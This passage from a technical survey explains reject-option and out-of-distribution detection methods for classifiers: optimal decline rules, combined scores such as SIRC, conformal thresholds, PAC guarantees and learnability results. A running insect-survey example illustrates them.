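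A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output for each query, so it can also decline ambiguous queries. Chow's rule is the simplest example. The designer can still add a dependent rejector without retraining the classifier, but the classifier must run on every query and output its probabilities or features as well as a label. How well the rejector works depends heavily on its measure of confidence. If it uses only probabilities, it will accept inputs like x = 10 in the earlier logistic example. Adding an anomaly score lets it decline both ambiguous and anomalous queries.

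An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, which has "decline" as an additional output. Training can adjust the classifier and rejector to each other, so this design can outperform the other two. It is also the hardest to add, because the designer has to retrain the classifier, needs detailed knowledge of how it works, and may have to develop a new learning algorithm. Training on familiar examples with a fixed penalty for declining teaches it to decline ambiguous inputs. To learn novelty rejection, it also needs examples of unfamiliar inputs or assumptions about them.

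### The optimal rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a system that knows the distributions of both familiar and OOD queries. Let π be the share of queries that are OOD, and let p_I(x) and p_O(x) be the densities of familiar and OOD inputs at x. Let r(x) be the classifier's expected error on familiar queries at x, with a cost of 1 for each wrong label. Three further costs apply:

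- ε₁ is the cost of declining a familiar query.
- ε₂ is the cost of answering an OOD query.
- ε₃ is the cost of declining an OOD query, which is lower than ε₂.

The derivation compares the two possible actions at a single input:

1. Answering has an expected cost proportional to π × p_O(x) × ε₂ + (1 − π) × p_I(x) × r(x).
2. Declining has an expected cost proportional to π × p_O(x) × ε₃ + (1 − π) × p_I(x) × ε₁.
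3. The system should decline when answering costs more. Subtracting the two expressions and dividing by (1 − π) × p_I(x) gives the rule.

With g(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x), the system should decline when

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × [π / (1 − π)] × g(x) > ε₁.

The first term is the classifier's doubt between the known classes. In the second, π / (1 − π) × g(x) gives the odds that the query is OOD, and ε₂ − ε₃ is the extra loss from answering if it is. When π is 0, the second term vanishes and the system declines when r(x) exceeds ε₁, which is Chow's rule. When the system answers, it should still choose the class with the lowest expected loss on familiar data.

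The rule also covers the inputs that Chow's theorem excluded. Franc and colleagues define g(x) as infinite where familiar inputs have zero density, so the system declines those inputs whenever OOD queries are possible. In Chow's two-class example, it would decline an input at 50 instead of dividing zero by zero.

For example, if ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ − ε₃ = 1 and π = 0.05, then π / (1 − π) is about 0.053.

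| r(x) | g(x) | Novelty term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.073 | Answer |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.526 | 0.546 | Decline as novel |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.255 | Decline as ambiguous |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.079 | 0.229 | Decline for both reasons together |

In the last row, the classifier has a 15% chance of error if the query is familiar, and there is a 7% chance that the query is OOD. Either risk alone would be below the 0.2 loss from declining, but together they exceed it.

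The decision also depends on how common OOD queries are. If π rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the novelty term in the first row rises to 0.25 and the system should decline that query too.

Franc and colleagues also consider a version that replaces the three ε costs with limits on the false alarm and missed alarm rates. Within those limits, the system minimizes its error rate on the familiar queries it answers. The best rule again compares r(x) + μ × g(x) with a threshold, where the weight μ and the threshold depend on the limits. This version does not require π, which few designers know before deployment.

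*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form from a limit on the share of queries the system may decline. The paper describes it as Chow's rule with a cut-off that varies from query to query. With the costs in the table, the system should answer only if the top class probability is at least 0.8 + 0.053 × g(x). When g(x) is 1.5, the required probability is 0.88. When g(x) exceeds 3.8, the required probability is above 1, so the system declines however confident the classifier is.

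A fixed cut-off on the top probability cannot replace a rule that also uses the anomaly score. Suppose a classifier is trained on two species of stonefly, and a third is missing from its training data. At one input, the true probabilities of the three species might be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and at another 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The classifier gives each of the two known species a probability of 0.5 at both inputs. A fixed cut-off therefore treats the inputs alike, although the missing species is nine times as likely at the second. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any cut-off there are cases like this where its decisions differ from the optimal ones.

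### Replacing the unknown density

The optimal rule is hard to apply because g depends on the distribution of OOD inputs, which the designer usually has not seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several theorems on when a system cannot learn OOD detection. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) extends this work to systems that must also catch the classifier's mistakes. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm that uses only familiar data, even an unlimited amount, can guarantee a result close to the optimal rule.

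If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, then p_O is constant, g(x) is proportional to 1 / p_I(x), and ranking queries by g is the same as ranking them by surprisal. But surprisal cannot replace g in a sum, because surprisal is a logarithm and an increase of 5 in it multiplies g by about 150. Other anomaly scores may have no fixed relation to g.

The usual practice is to put the anomaly score in place of g anyway and tune its weight. Franc, Prusa and Paplham call this a double-score method. It computes

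s(x) = s_r(x) + μ × s_g(x),

where s_r measures doubt and s_g measures unfamiliarity, and declines when s(x) is above a threshold. The designer chooses μ and the threshold using validation data that includes some OOD inputs. Those inputs need to resemble the ones that will arrive in use, so tuning reduces the problem of the unknown distribution without solving it.

Franc and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs. They combined the highest class probability with the nearest-neighbour distance in feature space. Each rule had to accept at least 80% of familiar images and at most 21% of OOD images.

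| Rule | Error rate on accepted familiar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.676% | 0.871 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.665% | 0.896 |
| Both | 0.652% | 0.896 |

The combination had the lowest error rate, but it made only about one fewer error per 7,700 accepted images than nearest neighbours alone, and its AUROC was no better. Combining the class probability with ViM gave an error rate of 0.676%, the same as the class probability alone.

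These small gains are slightly overestimated, because the weight and threshold were chosen on the same images used to report the error rate. A weight of zero recovers the first score and a very large weight recovers the second, so the combination could hardly do worse than either on those images. The results support using two scores, but they don't show how well a tuned weight would work on new kinds of OOD input.

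The choice of weight also depends on the scales of the two scores. *CORE* (2026) combines an energy score, which typically runs from 5 to 30, with a measure of direction in feature space that lies between −1 and 1. It standardizes each score using its mean and standard deviation on the training data, then adds the two with equal weight. The paper's description of the sum as flagging an input if either score is abnormal is only approximately true, because an unusually confident prediction can cancel an abnormal direction. If one score is three standard deviations on the safe side and the other is three on the suspicious side, the sum is zero.

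### Keeping the information in the softmax

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) measured how much worse OOD scores are than the class probability at catching the classifier's mistakes. They trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. For a standard network, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.90, the energy score 0.82 and ViM 0.81. In one test, the energy score detected OOD images better than the class probability only because it gave misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.

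Their remedy is SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. It mostly follows the class probability and gives the features a large influence only when they are very unusual. Let p be the highest class probability and z the number of standard deviations by which a feature-based score lies above its training average, with low values for unfamiliar inputs. With the recommended settings, the system declines when

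(1 − p) × (1 + e^(−(z + 3)))

is above a threshold. At z = 0 the second factor is 1.05, so for a typical image the result is almost the same as the softmax score. The factor is 2 at z = −3 and about 21 at z = −6. An image with p = 0.98 therefore has a score of 0.02 if its features are typical and 0.42 if they are six standard deviations below average.

These settings require only familiar data. SIRC was tested with the highest class probability and ViM's residual, which measures the part of the feature vector outside the usual subspace. The average AUROC for distinguishing OOD images from correctly classified ones rose from 0.910 to 0.926. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified images, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 43% to 35%. Across three types of network, the AUROC for catching the classifier's mistakes fell by less than 0.002.

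Most of this improvement came from easily recognised collections. The AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.982 on random noise but stayed at about 0.855 on ImageNet classes similar to the known ones. SIRC's main strength is that a bad anomaly score does little harm. On colonoscopy images, for example, the residual was worse than chance. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, had a missed alarm rate about 30 percentage points higher than energy alone, while SIRC with entropy and the residual was less than one point worse than entropy alone.

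SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies doubt by unfamiliarity, whereas the optimal rule adds them. If the classifier is nearly certain, the product can stay small even for a very strange input. With p = 0.9999 and a threshold of 0.2, the system would decline only if the feature score were more than ten standard deviations below average. Narasimhan and colleagues also note that the optimal rule does not have SIRC's form.

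### Estimating the density ratio from deployment data

A designer can estimate g more directly by recording the queries a deployed system receives, without labeling them. BugID's operators, for example, could keep the photographs of everything that came up in the net.

Let ρ be the share of recorded queries that are OOD. The density of recorded queries at x is ρ × p_O(x) + (1 − ρ) × p_I(x). Dividing by p_I(x) gives a ratio

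q(x) = ρ × g(x) + (1 − ρ), so g(x) = [q(x) − (1 − ρ)] / ρ.

An ordinary two-class classifier can estimate q(x) by learning to tell recorded queries from training inputs. If ρ is 0.1 and a kind of photograph is 1.4 times as common among recorded queries as in the training data, then g is (1.4 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 5. Photographs that never come from an OOD source have a ratio of 0.9, which gives g = 0.

The designer also has to estimate ρ. Narasimhan and colleagues use inputs that are certainly familiar, for which the ratio q should equal 1 − ρ. POSCOD, the method in *SCOD*, learns ρ along with the two-class classifier. It assumes that the OOD distribution does not contain a share of ordinary familiar data, since that share would be indistinguishable from the familiar queries in the recordings.

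Franc, Paplham and Prusa tested POSCOD on ImageNet with unlabelled data that was half OOD. The table gives a combined error, in percent, where lower is better. It averages the error rate on accepted familiar images with the missed alarm rate at each acceptance rate for familiar images, then averages the results across acceptance rates. SSB-hard contains classes similar to ImageNet's. GradNorm and ReAct are existing anomaly scores that use only familiar data.

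| Rule | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability alone | 17.5 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| SIRC with GradNorm | 17.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Weighted sum with ReAct | 17.9 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's estimate of g | 14.3 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Weighted sum with POSCOD's estimate of g | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

With ordinary anomaly scores, neither way of combining is consistently better, and neither helps much on SSB-hard. With a good estimate of g, the weighted sum performs much better, as the theory predicts. The quality of the estimate therefore seems to matter more than the choice of formula until the estimate is accurate, when the choice becomes very important.

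POSCOD was tested under favourable conditions, because its unlabelled data contained images from the same OOD collection as the test. Narasimhan and colleagues also tried their method with mismatched collections. They trained a CIFAR-100 classifier and compared two plug-in estimators, which put estimates of r and g into the optimal rule. One learned g from an unlabelled mixture, and the other used an existing anomaly score in place of a learned g. When the mixture contained the same kind of OOD image as the test, the estimator that learned g did best on five of seven collections. When the mixture contained varied images from another source, the estimator that used the existing score did better on four of five.

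That second version can also fail. On ImageNet, with an anomaly score based on the size of the feature vector, it did worse than the class probability alone on all eight OOD collections. With ViM's residual, it did better on five of the eight. The optimal formula can still perform badly when the substitute for g is poor. A designer with only familiar data is therefore probably safer with SIRC, while one with recordings from the place of use has good reason to estimate g and add it.

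### Two tests in sequence

A simpler design applies a separate threshold to each score. The system declines any query whose anomaly score is too high, then any remaining query whose top class probability is too low. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue for this design and tune the two thresholds together. Separate thresholds remove the need to put the scores on one scale, and they provide a reason for each refusal. The order of the tests does not affect which queries the system answers.

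But two separate tests can't add up moderate risks. In the earlier numerical example, the optimal rule's r term reaches 0.2 when r is 0.2, and its g term reaches 0.2 when g is 3.8. A system with those two cut-offs would answer the query with r = 0.15 and g = 1.5, which the optimal rule declines. It would even answer one with r = 0.19 and g = 3.7, where the two terms add up to 0.38. Lowering both cut-offs would make the system decline these queries, but it would also decline some that are risky on only one count and worth answering.

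The best pair of thresholds does at least as well as either score alone on the same data, because the designer can set one threshold to accept everything. On a standard collection of benchmarks, Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding a specialised anomaly score to the class probability brought notable gains when the OOD images were very different from the familiar ones, but marginal gains when they were similar. SIRC showed the same pattern, so BugID's unfamiliar stoneflies would probably remain difficult with either method.

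### Scoring the risk of accepting and rejecting

The rules so far decide whether to answer. A system that identifies individual faces or whales may already have made that decision, and the remaining problem is choosing which decisions to check. Its possible errors are accepting an unknown individual, confusing two known ones, and rejecting a known one. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a score, MPRisk, that estimates the chance of each error given the decision.

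Suppose the probabilities for a photograph are 0.6 for whale A, 0.3 for whale B and 0.1 for an unknown whale. If the system accepts the photograph as whale A, the risk of accepting an unknown whale is 0.1 and the risk of confusing two known ones is 0.3. If it rejects the photograph as unknown, the risk of a false rejection is 0.9. To calculate such probabilities, MPRisk assumes that unknown individuals are spread evenly over the feature space and that a query has a prior probability of 0.5 of showing one. It thus explicitly assumes a distribution of unknowns, which other methods try to learn or replace.

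A blurred photograph of a known whale may have features far from those of every known individual, so the model assigns a very high probability to the whale being unknown. MPRisk therefore adds a penalty for rejections based on poor-quality images. The final score is a weighted sum of the three risks and this penalty, with weights tuned on labelled validation data.

The weights matter much more than the penalty. Erlygin and colleagues measured how well the score ranked wrong decisions above right ones, on a scale where random order scores 0 and perfect order scores 1. On one face recognition benchmark, equal weights gave 0.44 and tuned weights gave 0.83, because many small risks of false rejection dominated the equally weighted sum. Removing the penalty and retuning made almost no difference there. With tuned weights, MPRisk matched or beat the other established scores in all 12 tests on images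 and audio. On a text benchmark where nearly all errors were false rejections, an older method with a more flexible learned formula did better. A logistic regression trained on the same validation errors, with 14 features including MPRisk's own components, performed about as well as MPRisk in many of the tests.

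## Setting the threshold and what can be guaranteed

Every score described so far needs a threshold τ before a system can decline anything. A designer can choose τ to fix the false alarm rate, for example so that the gate declines only 5% of the insects it should accept. This requires only familiar inputs held out from training. The designer can instead fix the missed alarm rate, for example so that the gate catches 95% of the insects from outside the 54 taxa, but this requires knowledge of the OOD inputs, which designers usually lack.

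Let F₀(τ) be the share of in-distribution inputs with an anomaly score of at most τ, and let Fₐ(τ) be the corresponding share of OOD inputs. The false alarm rate is 1 − F₀(τ), and the missed alarm rate is Fₐ(τ).

### Fixing the false alarm rate

The obvious method is to score some held-out familiar inputs and set τ so that 5% of them score above it. Conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching guarantees to the output of any model, makes this precise. Its central quantity is the p-value, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, define as the share of examples that are at least as strange as the new one, counting the new one itself. For an anomaly score and n held-out familiar inputs, this gives

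p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least A(x)) / (n + 1).

The gate declines a query x when its p-value, p(x), is at most 0.05. Suppose the designer has held out 199 inputs. If five of them score at least as high as the query, the p-value is 6/200, or 0.03, and the gate declines. If 20 do, the p-value is 21/200, or 0.105, and the classifier answers. With fewer than 19 held-out inputs, the p-value is always above 0.05, so the gate never declines.

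The chance of declining a familiar query is at most 5% if the query and the held-out inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. The bound holds because an exchangeable query is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 scores, so its chance of being among the ten highest is 10/200.

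This argument holds for any score, good or bad, so it provides no guarantee about missed alarms. If a designer replaced the anomaly score with a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the gate would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

Exchangeability can fail even when every query belongs to a known class. BugID's training set represents every taxon equally, but a few taxa may dominate a real stream. If those taxa tend to have high anomaly scores, the false alarm rate will be above 5%. A new camera can also raise the rate. The designer cannot reuse training inputs as held-out inputs either, because a nearest-neighbour score, for instance, is zero for any stored input.

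The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over the held-out samples the designer might have collected. The actual rate usually lies between about 2% and 8% with 199 held-out inputs, and between 4% and 6% with 1,999.

### Fixing the missed alarm rate

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) showed how to fix the missed alarm rate at a chosen level without labelled OOD inputs. Their motivating case is an insect survey like BugID's, in which a scientist examines every specimen the gate declines. The method needs a clean sample of familiar inputs, an unlabelled sample of queries from deployment, and the share α of OOD inputs in the unlabelled sample, of which scientists may have a reasonable estimate from experience.

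The method uses the same algebra as the density-ratio estimates in the previous section, but applies it to scores instead of inputs. Let Fₘ(τ) be the share of the unlabelled sample that scores at most τ. That sample is a mixture, so

Fₘ(τ) = (1 − α) × F₀(τ) + α × Fₐ(τ),

and therefore

Fₐ(τ) = [Fₘ(τ) − (1 − α) × F₀(τ)] / α.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the anomaly score of every input in both samples.
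2. For each candidate threshold, count the shares F₀ and Fₘ that score at or below it.
3. Use the formula to estimate Fₐ.
4. Choose the largest threshold at which the estimate of Fₐ is at most q, the tolerated missed alarm rate.

Choosing the largest such threshold keeps false alarms as low as possible.

For example, suppose the unlabelled sample contains 10,000 specimens, of which 10% are foreign. At some threshold, F₀ is 0.97 and Fₘ is 0.878, so 8,780 specimens score at or below it. These should include 97% of the 9,000 familiar specimens, or 8,730. The other 50 must be foreign, which is 5% of the 1,000 foreign specimens. So, without identifying any foreign specimens, we can calculate that the gate catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 3%.

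The method is sensitive to sampling error because it finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. If chance had put 8,830 specimens below the threshold instead of 8,780, the estimate of missed specimens would have doubled to 100. An error of 0.005 in Fₘ changes Fₐ by 0.05. Random variation in a sample of 10,000 gives Fₘ a standard error of about 0.003, which becomes 0.03 in Fₐ. With a sample of 1,000, the standard error of Fₐ is about 0.10, twice the value of Fₐ itself.

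### The sample-size theorem

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, extended the method and calculated how much data it needs. Their guarantee is of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) type, which allows a small error ε and a small probability δ of failing altogether. If each sample contains n inputs and

n > ½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²,

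then with probability at least 1 − δ the threshold catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of OOD inputs. A designer who wants to catch 95% might therefore set q to 0.03 and ε to 0.02.

The theorem requires large samples. With δ = 0.05, each sample needs about 1.97 million inputs for ε = 0.02 and α = 0.1, and about 71,000 for ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2. If ε stays at 0.05 but α falls to 0.01, the requirement rises to about 35 million. The samples must be this large because the formula for Fₐ divides by α. To keep the error in Fₐ below ε, the proof requires both F₀ and Fₘ to be accurate to within αε/(2 − α) at every threshold, which is about 0.001 in the first case.

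The guarantee on missed alarms holds for any anomaly detector, however bad, because with a bad detector the algorithm chooses a low threshold and declines more of the familiar inputs. A designer can't require both a low missed alarm rate and a low false alarm rate, since the detector may not separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs well enough. But the designer can use the clean sample to estimate the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold. With 10,000 clean inputs, a related bound says the true rate is no more than about 1.5 percentage points above the observed one.

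If collecting inputs is expensive, Liu and colleagues find that the designer should split the budget about equally between the two samples when α is small, and put more into the unlabelled one as α grows. It also helps to raise α, for example by taking the unlabelled sample from a stream with more foreign insects. The threshold remains valid in streams where foreign insects are rarer, as long as the kinds of foreign insect and their relative proportions stay the same.

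### How the method did in experiments

The theorem requires much larger samples than the method needed in tests. Liu and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with nine features, using an isolation forest as the detector and aiming to catch 95% of OOD inputs. With α = 0.1, the method caught an average of 91% with 100 inputs in each sample, 93% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. Under the theorem, guaranteeing the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved with 10,000 inputs would take about 860,000. With α = 0.01, the method did worse, catching 71% of OOD inputs with samples of 100, which contain about one OOD input each, and 92% with samples of 10,000.

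They then divided the classes of eight real data sets into known and novel ones. The table gives average results for α = 0.1, again with a target of 95%. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs) are image collections, and the others are tables of measurements. The last column gives the false alarm rate when the designer wrongly sets α to 0.108.

| Data set | Inputs per sample | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarm rate, α set to 0.108 |
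|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 25.4% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 42.7% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 81.6% |

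The detection rates are all fairly close to the target, but the false alarm rates range from 0.06% to 85% across the six tables of measurements and all the values of α tested. This variation comes mainly from how well the detector separates known from novel classes. On Tiny ImageNet, where the score was the highest class probability, the gate roughly met its detection target by catching 91% of the novel images, but it also declined nearly two thirds of the familiar ones, which few users would want.

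If the designer's value α′ is higher than the true α, the guarantee still holds provided that OOD inputs tend to have higher scores than familiar ones. However, the threshold will be lower than necessary, so more familiar inputs will be rejected. On the six tables of measurements, overestimates of up to 0.01 raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by as much as 24.6 points.

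With unlimited data, the cost can be even higher. Step 4 then requires

(α′ − α) × F₀(τ) + α × Fₐ(τ) ≤ q × α′.

If α is 0.10, α′ is 0.11 and q is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0055, so F₀ can be at most 0.55 and the false alarm rate is at least 45%, even with a detector that separates the two groups perfectly. The increases in the experiments were smaller because, when samples are limited, random dips in the estimate of Fₐ let the algorithm choose a higher threshold.

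### Why the data cannot reveal the share of OOD inputs

If a designer has no good value for α, the two samples can at least rule out values that are too low. In the example with F₀ = 0.97 and Fₘ = 0.878, setting α to 0.05 gives a missed alarm rate of −0.87, which is impossible. The lowest α that avoids a negative rate at that threshold is about 0.095.

They do not rule out values that are too high. If α is 0.2, the same figures give a missed alarm rate of 0.51. That would be the true rate if 20% of the specimens were foreign and half of those had scores distributed exactly like those of familiar insects, which could happen with lookalike species. The two samples look the same in both cases, so the same gate may be missing 5% of foreign specimens or 51%.

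Researchers therefore either assume that familiar and OOD scores are sufficiently different or estimate the smallest α that fits the data. But the guarantee needs an upper bound on α, and Liu and colleagues know of no method that provides a useful one in this setting without further assumptions.

They still compared nine estimators of α. Some train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and calculate α from its output. The one they introduced tries increasing values of α until the implied distribution of OOD scores is valid, apart from the random variation that repeated resampling would produce. On artificial data, where familiar and OOD inputs overlapped little, every estimator except SPY moved towards the true α as the samples grew. On the six tables of measurements, SPY consistently overestimated α, which led to high false alarm rates. The other four estimators tested on those tables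 gave broadly similar results, and with enough data their thresholds were close to those for the true α. The new estimator was among the best, but it seriously underestimated α on Covertype when it used isolation forest scores.

Liu and colleagues recommend computing three of the estimates and using their own if all three agree. This seems reasonable for setting a threshold, but agreement between the estimators doesn't rule out foreign inputs that score just like familiar ones.

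Labelling some of the recorded queries may be a better use of effort. If an entomologist identifies 500 randomly chosen specimens and α is 0.1, about 50 will be foreign. The designer can then set τ just below the lowest of those 50 scores and have 95% confidence that the gate will miss at most about 6% of foreign specimens. This doesn't require knowing α. One lookalike among the 50 could push τ very low and cause many false alarms, but the designer would at least learn that lookalikes exist.

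### If future OOD inputs differ from past ones

Both the unlabelled method and the one based on 50 labelled specimens assume that future OOD inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, so the mix of kinds must stay the same even if the share of OOD inputs changes.

Suppose 80% of the foreign items in the recorded sample are pebbles and leaves, and 20% are unfamiliar insects. The gate catches all of the pebbles and leaves and 75% of the insects, so its overall detection rate is 95%. If the proportions are reversed in another stream, the overall rate falls to 80%, even though the gate and the kinds of items are the same. A kind of item that was absent from the recorded sample could have any detection rate.

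Liu and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate for insect surveys but not for settings with an adversary, who can look for inputs that the gate accepts. The assumption fits best when a survey returns to the same streams in the same season. A designer can record a new sample every season and recompute the threshold, but this requires a new α each time and protects only later queries.

### What a system can learn from familiar data alone

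A system with no sample of deployment queries has to rely on its familiar data. Fang and colleagues studied when that data can be enough. They call OOD detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest loss possible for its type of model. The same convergence rate must hold for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

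If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial type of model, because the two can overlap. For example, if a known species and a lookalike can produce the same photograph, the best decision depends on how common the lookalike is, which can't be learned from familiar data. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which covers all thresholds, so the problem isn't only choosing the right one.

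In ordinary classification, a model type is normally learnable if it has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs it can divide into two groups in every possible way. But OOD detection is not learnable for such a model type if it can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar, even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and OOD inputs may lie in those gaps.

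For standard neural networks of a suitable size, including detectors that use the softmax or energy score, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but the number of possible 224 by 224 pixel colour photographs has more than 360,000 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

The most useful positive result applies when every OOD input is at least some minimum distance from every familiar input. If the input space is also closed and bounded and the known classes are learnable, nearest-neighbour detection works with enough data, because every familiar query then has a close neighbour in the training set and no OOD query does. Pebbles may meet the distance condition in a good feature space, but unknown stoneflies may not. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of OOD inputs that similar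 to familiar ones as an open question, and conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Some of the pessimism comes from the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is sufficient in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the required size depend on the case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and they provide algorithms for all the learnable cases. However, a designer who does not know which case applies may not know when the training set is large enough.

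### Rejection with unlabelled test data

Unlabelled test data make much stronger guarantees possible, even against an adversary. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider a classifier that trains on one distribution, P, and then receives queries from an arbitrary distribution, Q. The system has labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for two classes:

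1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of models for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test queries as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search on the rest.
4. Stop when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a chosen share of the test queries.

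The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to the family of models. That rule agrees with h on the training examples, because h labels them all correctly. If h still mislabelled more than the chosen share of test queries, the search would not stop, because it would find the correct rule or one that disagreed with h even more. The algorithm also rejects few new inputs from P, because they resemble the training examples, which it never rejects.

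More precisely, let d be the VC dimension of the family, let n be the size of each sample, and let

e = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system wrongly answers at most a fraction 2e of queries from Q and rejects at most a fraction e of inputs from P. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, these limits are about 20% and 10%. With ten million examples in each sample, they are about 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, because the number of examples must grow in proportion to d divided by the square of the error.

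The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The theorem puts no fixed limit on the rejection rate on Q, and if the distributions don't overlap, rejecting every query from Q may be the right decision.

A second version of the guarantee limits errors on the recorded queries themselves, even if an adversary who knows h chose all of them. This version doesn't assume that future OOD inputs resemble past ones. However, the system has to wait for the whole batch before it answers, which is easy for a stream survey but impossible for a car.

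Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified variant of the algorithm on eight handwritten lower-case letters. This variant trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects the queries that look most like test inputs. In one test, half of the queries were capital letters. In another, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and repeated it 3,000 times with tiny changes. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the remaining queries and rejected few familiar letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, a network trained with its own reject option but without the test queries, handled the capitals very well but failed on the repeated images, because each one looks normal by itself and only the number of near-copies is suspicious.

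The theorem is hard to apply to BugID mainly because it assumes that a fixed rule gives every query a correct label among the classifier's classes. This assumption is reasonable when the question is, for example, whether a lung scan is abnormal, because a scan that shows a new disease still has a correct answer. But an insect from a novel species has no correct label among BugID's 54 taxa. The theorem could cover that insect only if the designer asked a different question, such as whether the specimen is a stonefly.

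### Guarantees on the answers a system gives

Recent work guarantees the error rate of accepted answers rather than the detection of OOD inputs. Conformal prediction can do this by provisionally giving the query each possible label, computing a p-value for each, and keeping the labels whose p-value is above a chosen level s. For two-class problems, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn the result into a reject option. If one label remains, the system answers with it. If both remain, it declines because the query is ambiguous, and if neither remains, it declines because the query is novel.

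In the basic version of the method, which learns the true label after each query, the correct label is missing from the set with probability s. It is always missing from an empty set and never missing from a set of two, so the error rate on accepted answers is

(s − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one label.

If s is 0.05 and 2% of sets are empty and 78% have one label, then the error rate for accepted answers is 3.8%. If no sets are empty and 80% have one label, it is 6.25%, which is higher than the 5% the user chose. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used incorrect error rates for accepted answers. A system that is calibrated only once needs a further correction for the limited size of its calibration set.

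Selecting which queries to answer can invalidate a conformal guarantee. If the designer sets the cut-off for accepting queries using only the calibration data, the cut-off depends on the calibration inputs but not on the new query, so they are no longer exchangeable after selection. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid this by including the new query's confidence score in the calculation. Their method guarantees both a minimum coverage and a maximum expected loss on accepted queries, but it must recompute the cut-off for every query. A faster version reuses the calibration cut-offs and has a guarantee that holds with high probability. Both versions return a set of labels and can meet the limit on loss by making the set larger, but this doesn't help if the correct label is not among the classifier's possible labels.

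Designers also tend to try many thresholds and keep the one with the best results, which makes those results look better than they are. To account for this, Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, have the designer fix a list of candidate thresholds using one part of the data and test them on another. With a chosen probability, the selected thresholds meet a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage, and the designer also gets a lower bound on the system's net value after the cost of declining. If no candidate passes, the procedure reports that the targets are infeasible. On one image dataset, it could certify coverage 22 percentage points higher than an older type of bound, but on another it had no advantage.

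This certificate requires independent data from a single distribution, and Yu and Liu do not claim that it holds if that distribution changes. Suppose it limits selective risk to 5%, but 10% of the queries the deployed system answers come from novel classes. The error rate could then be as high as 14.5%. This would not contradict the theorem, which applies only to queries from the original distribution.

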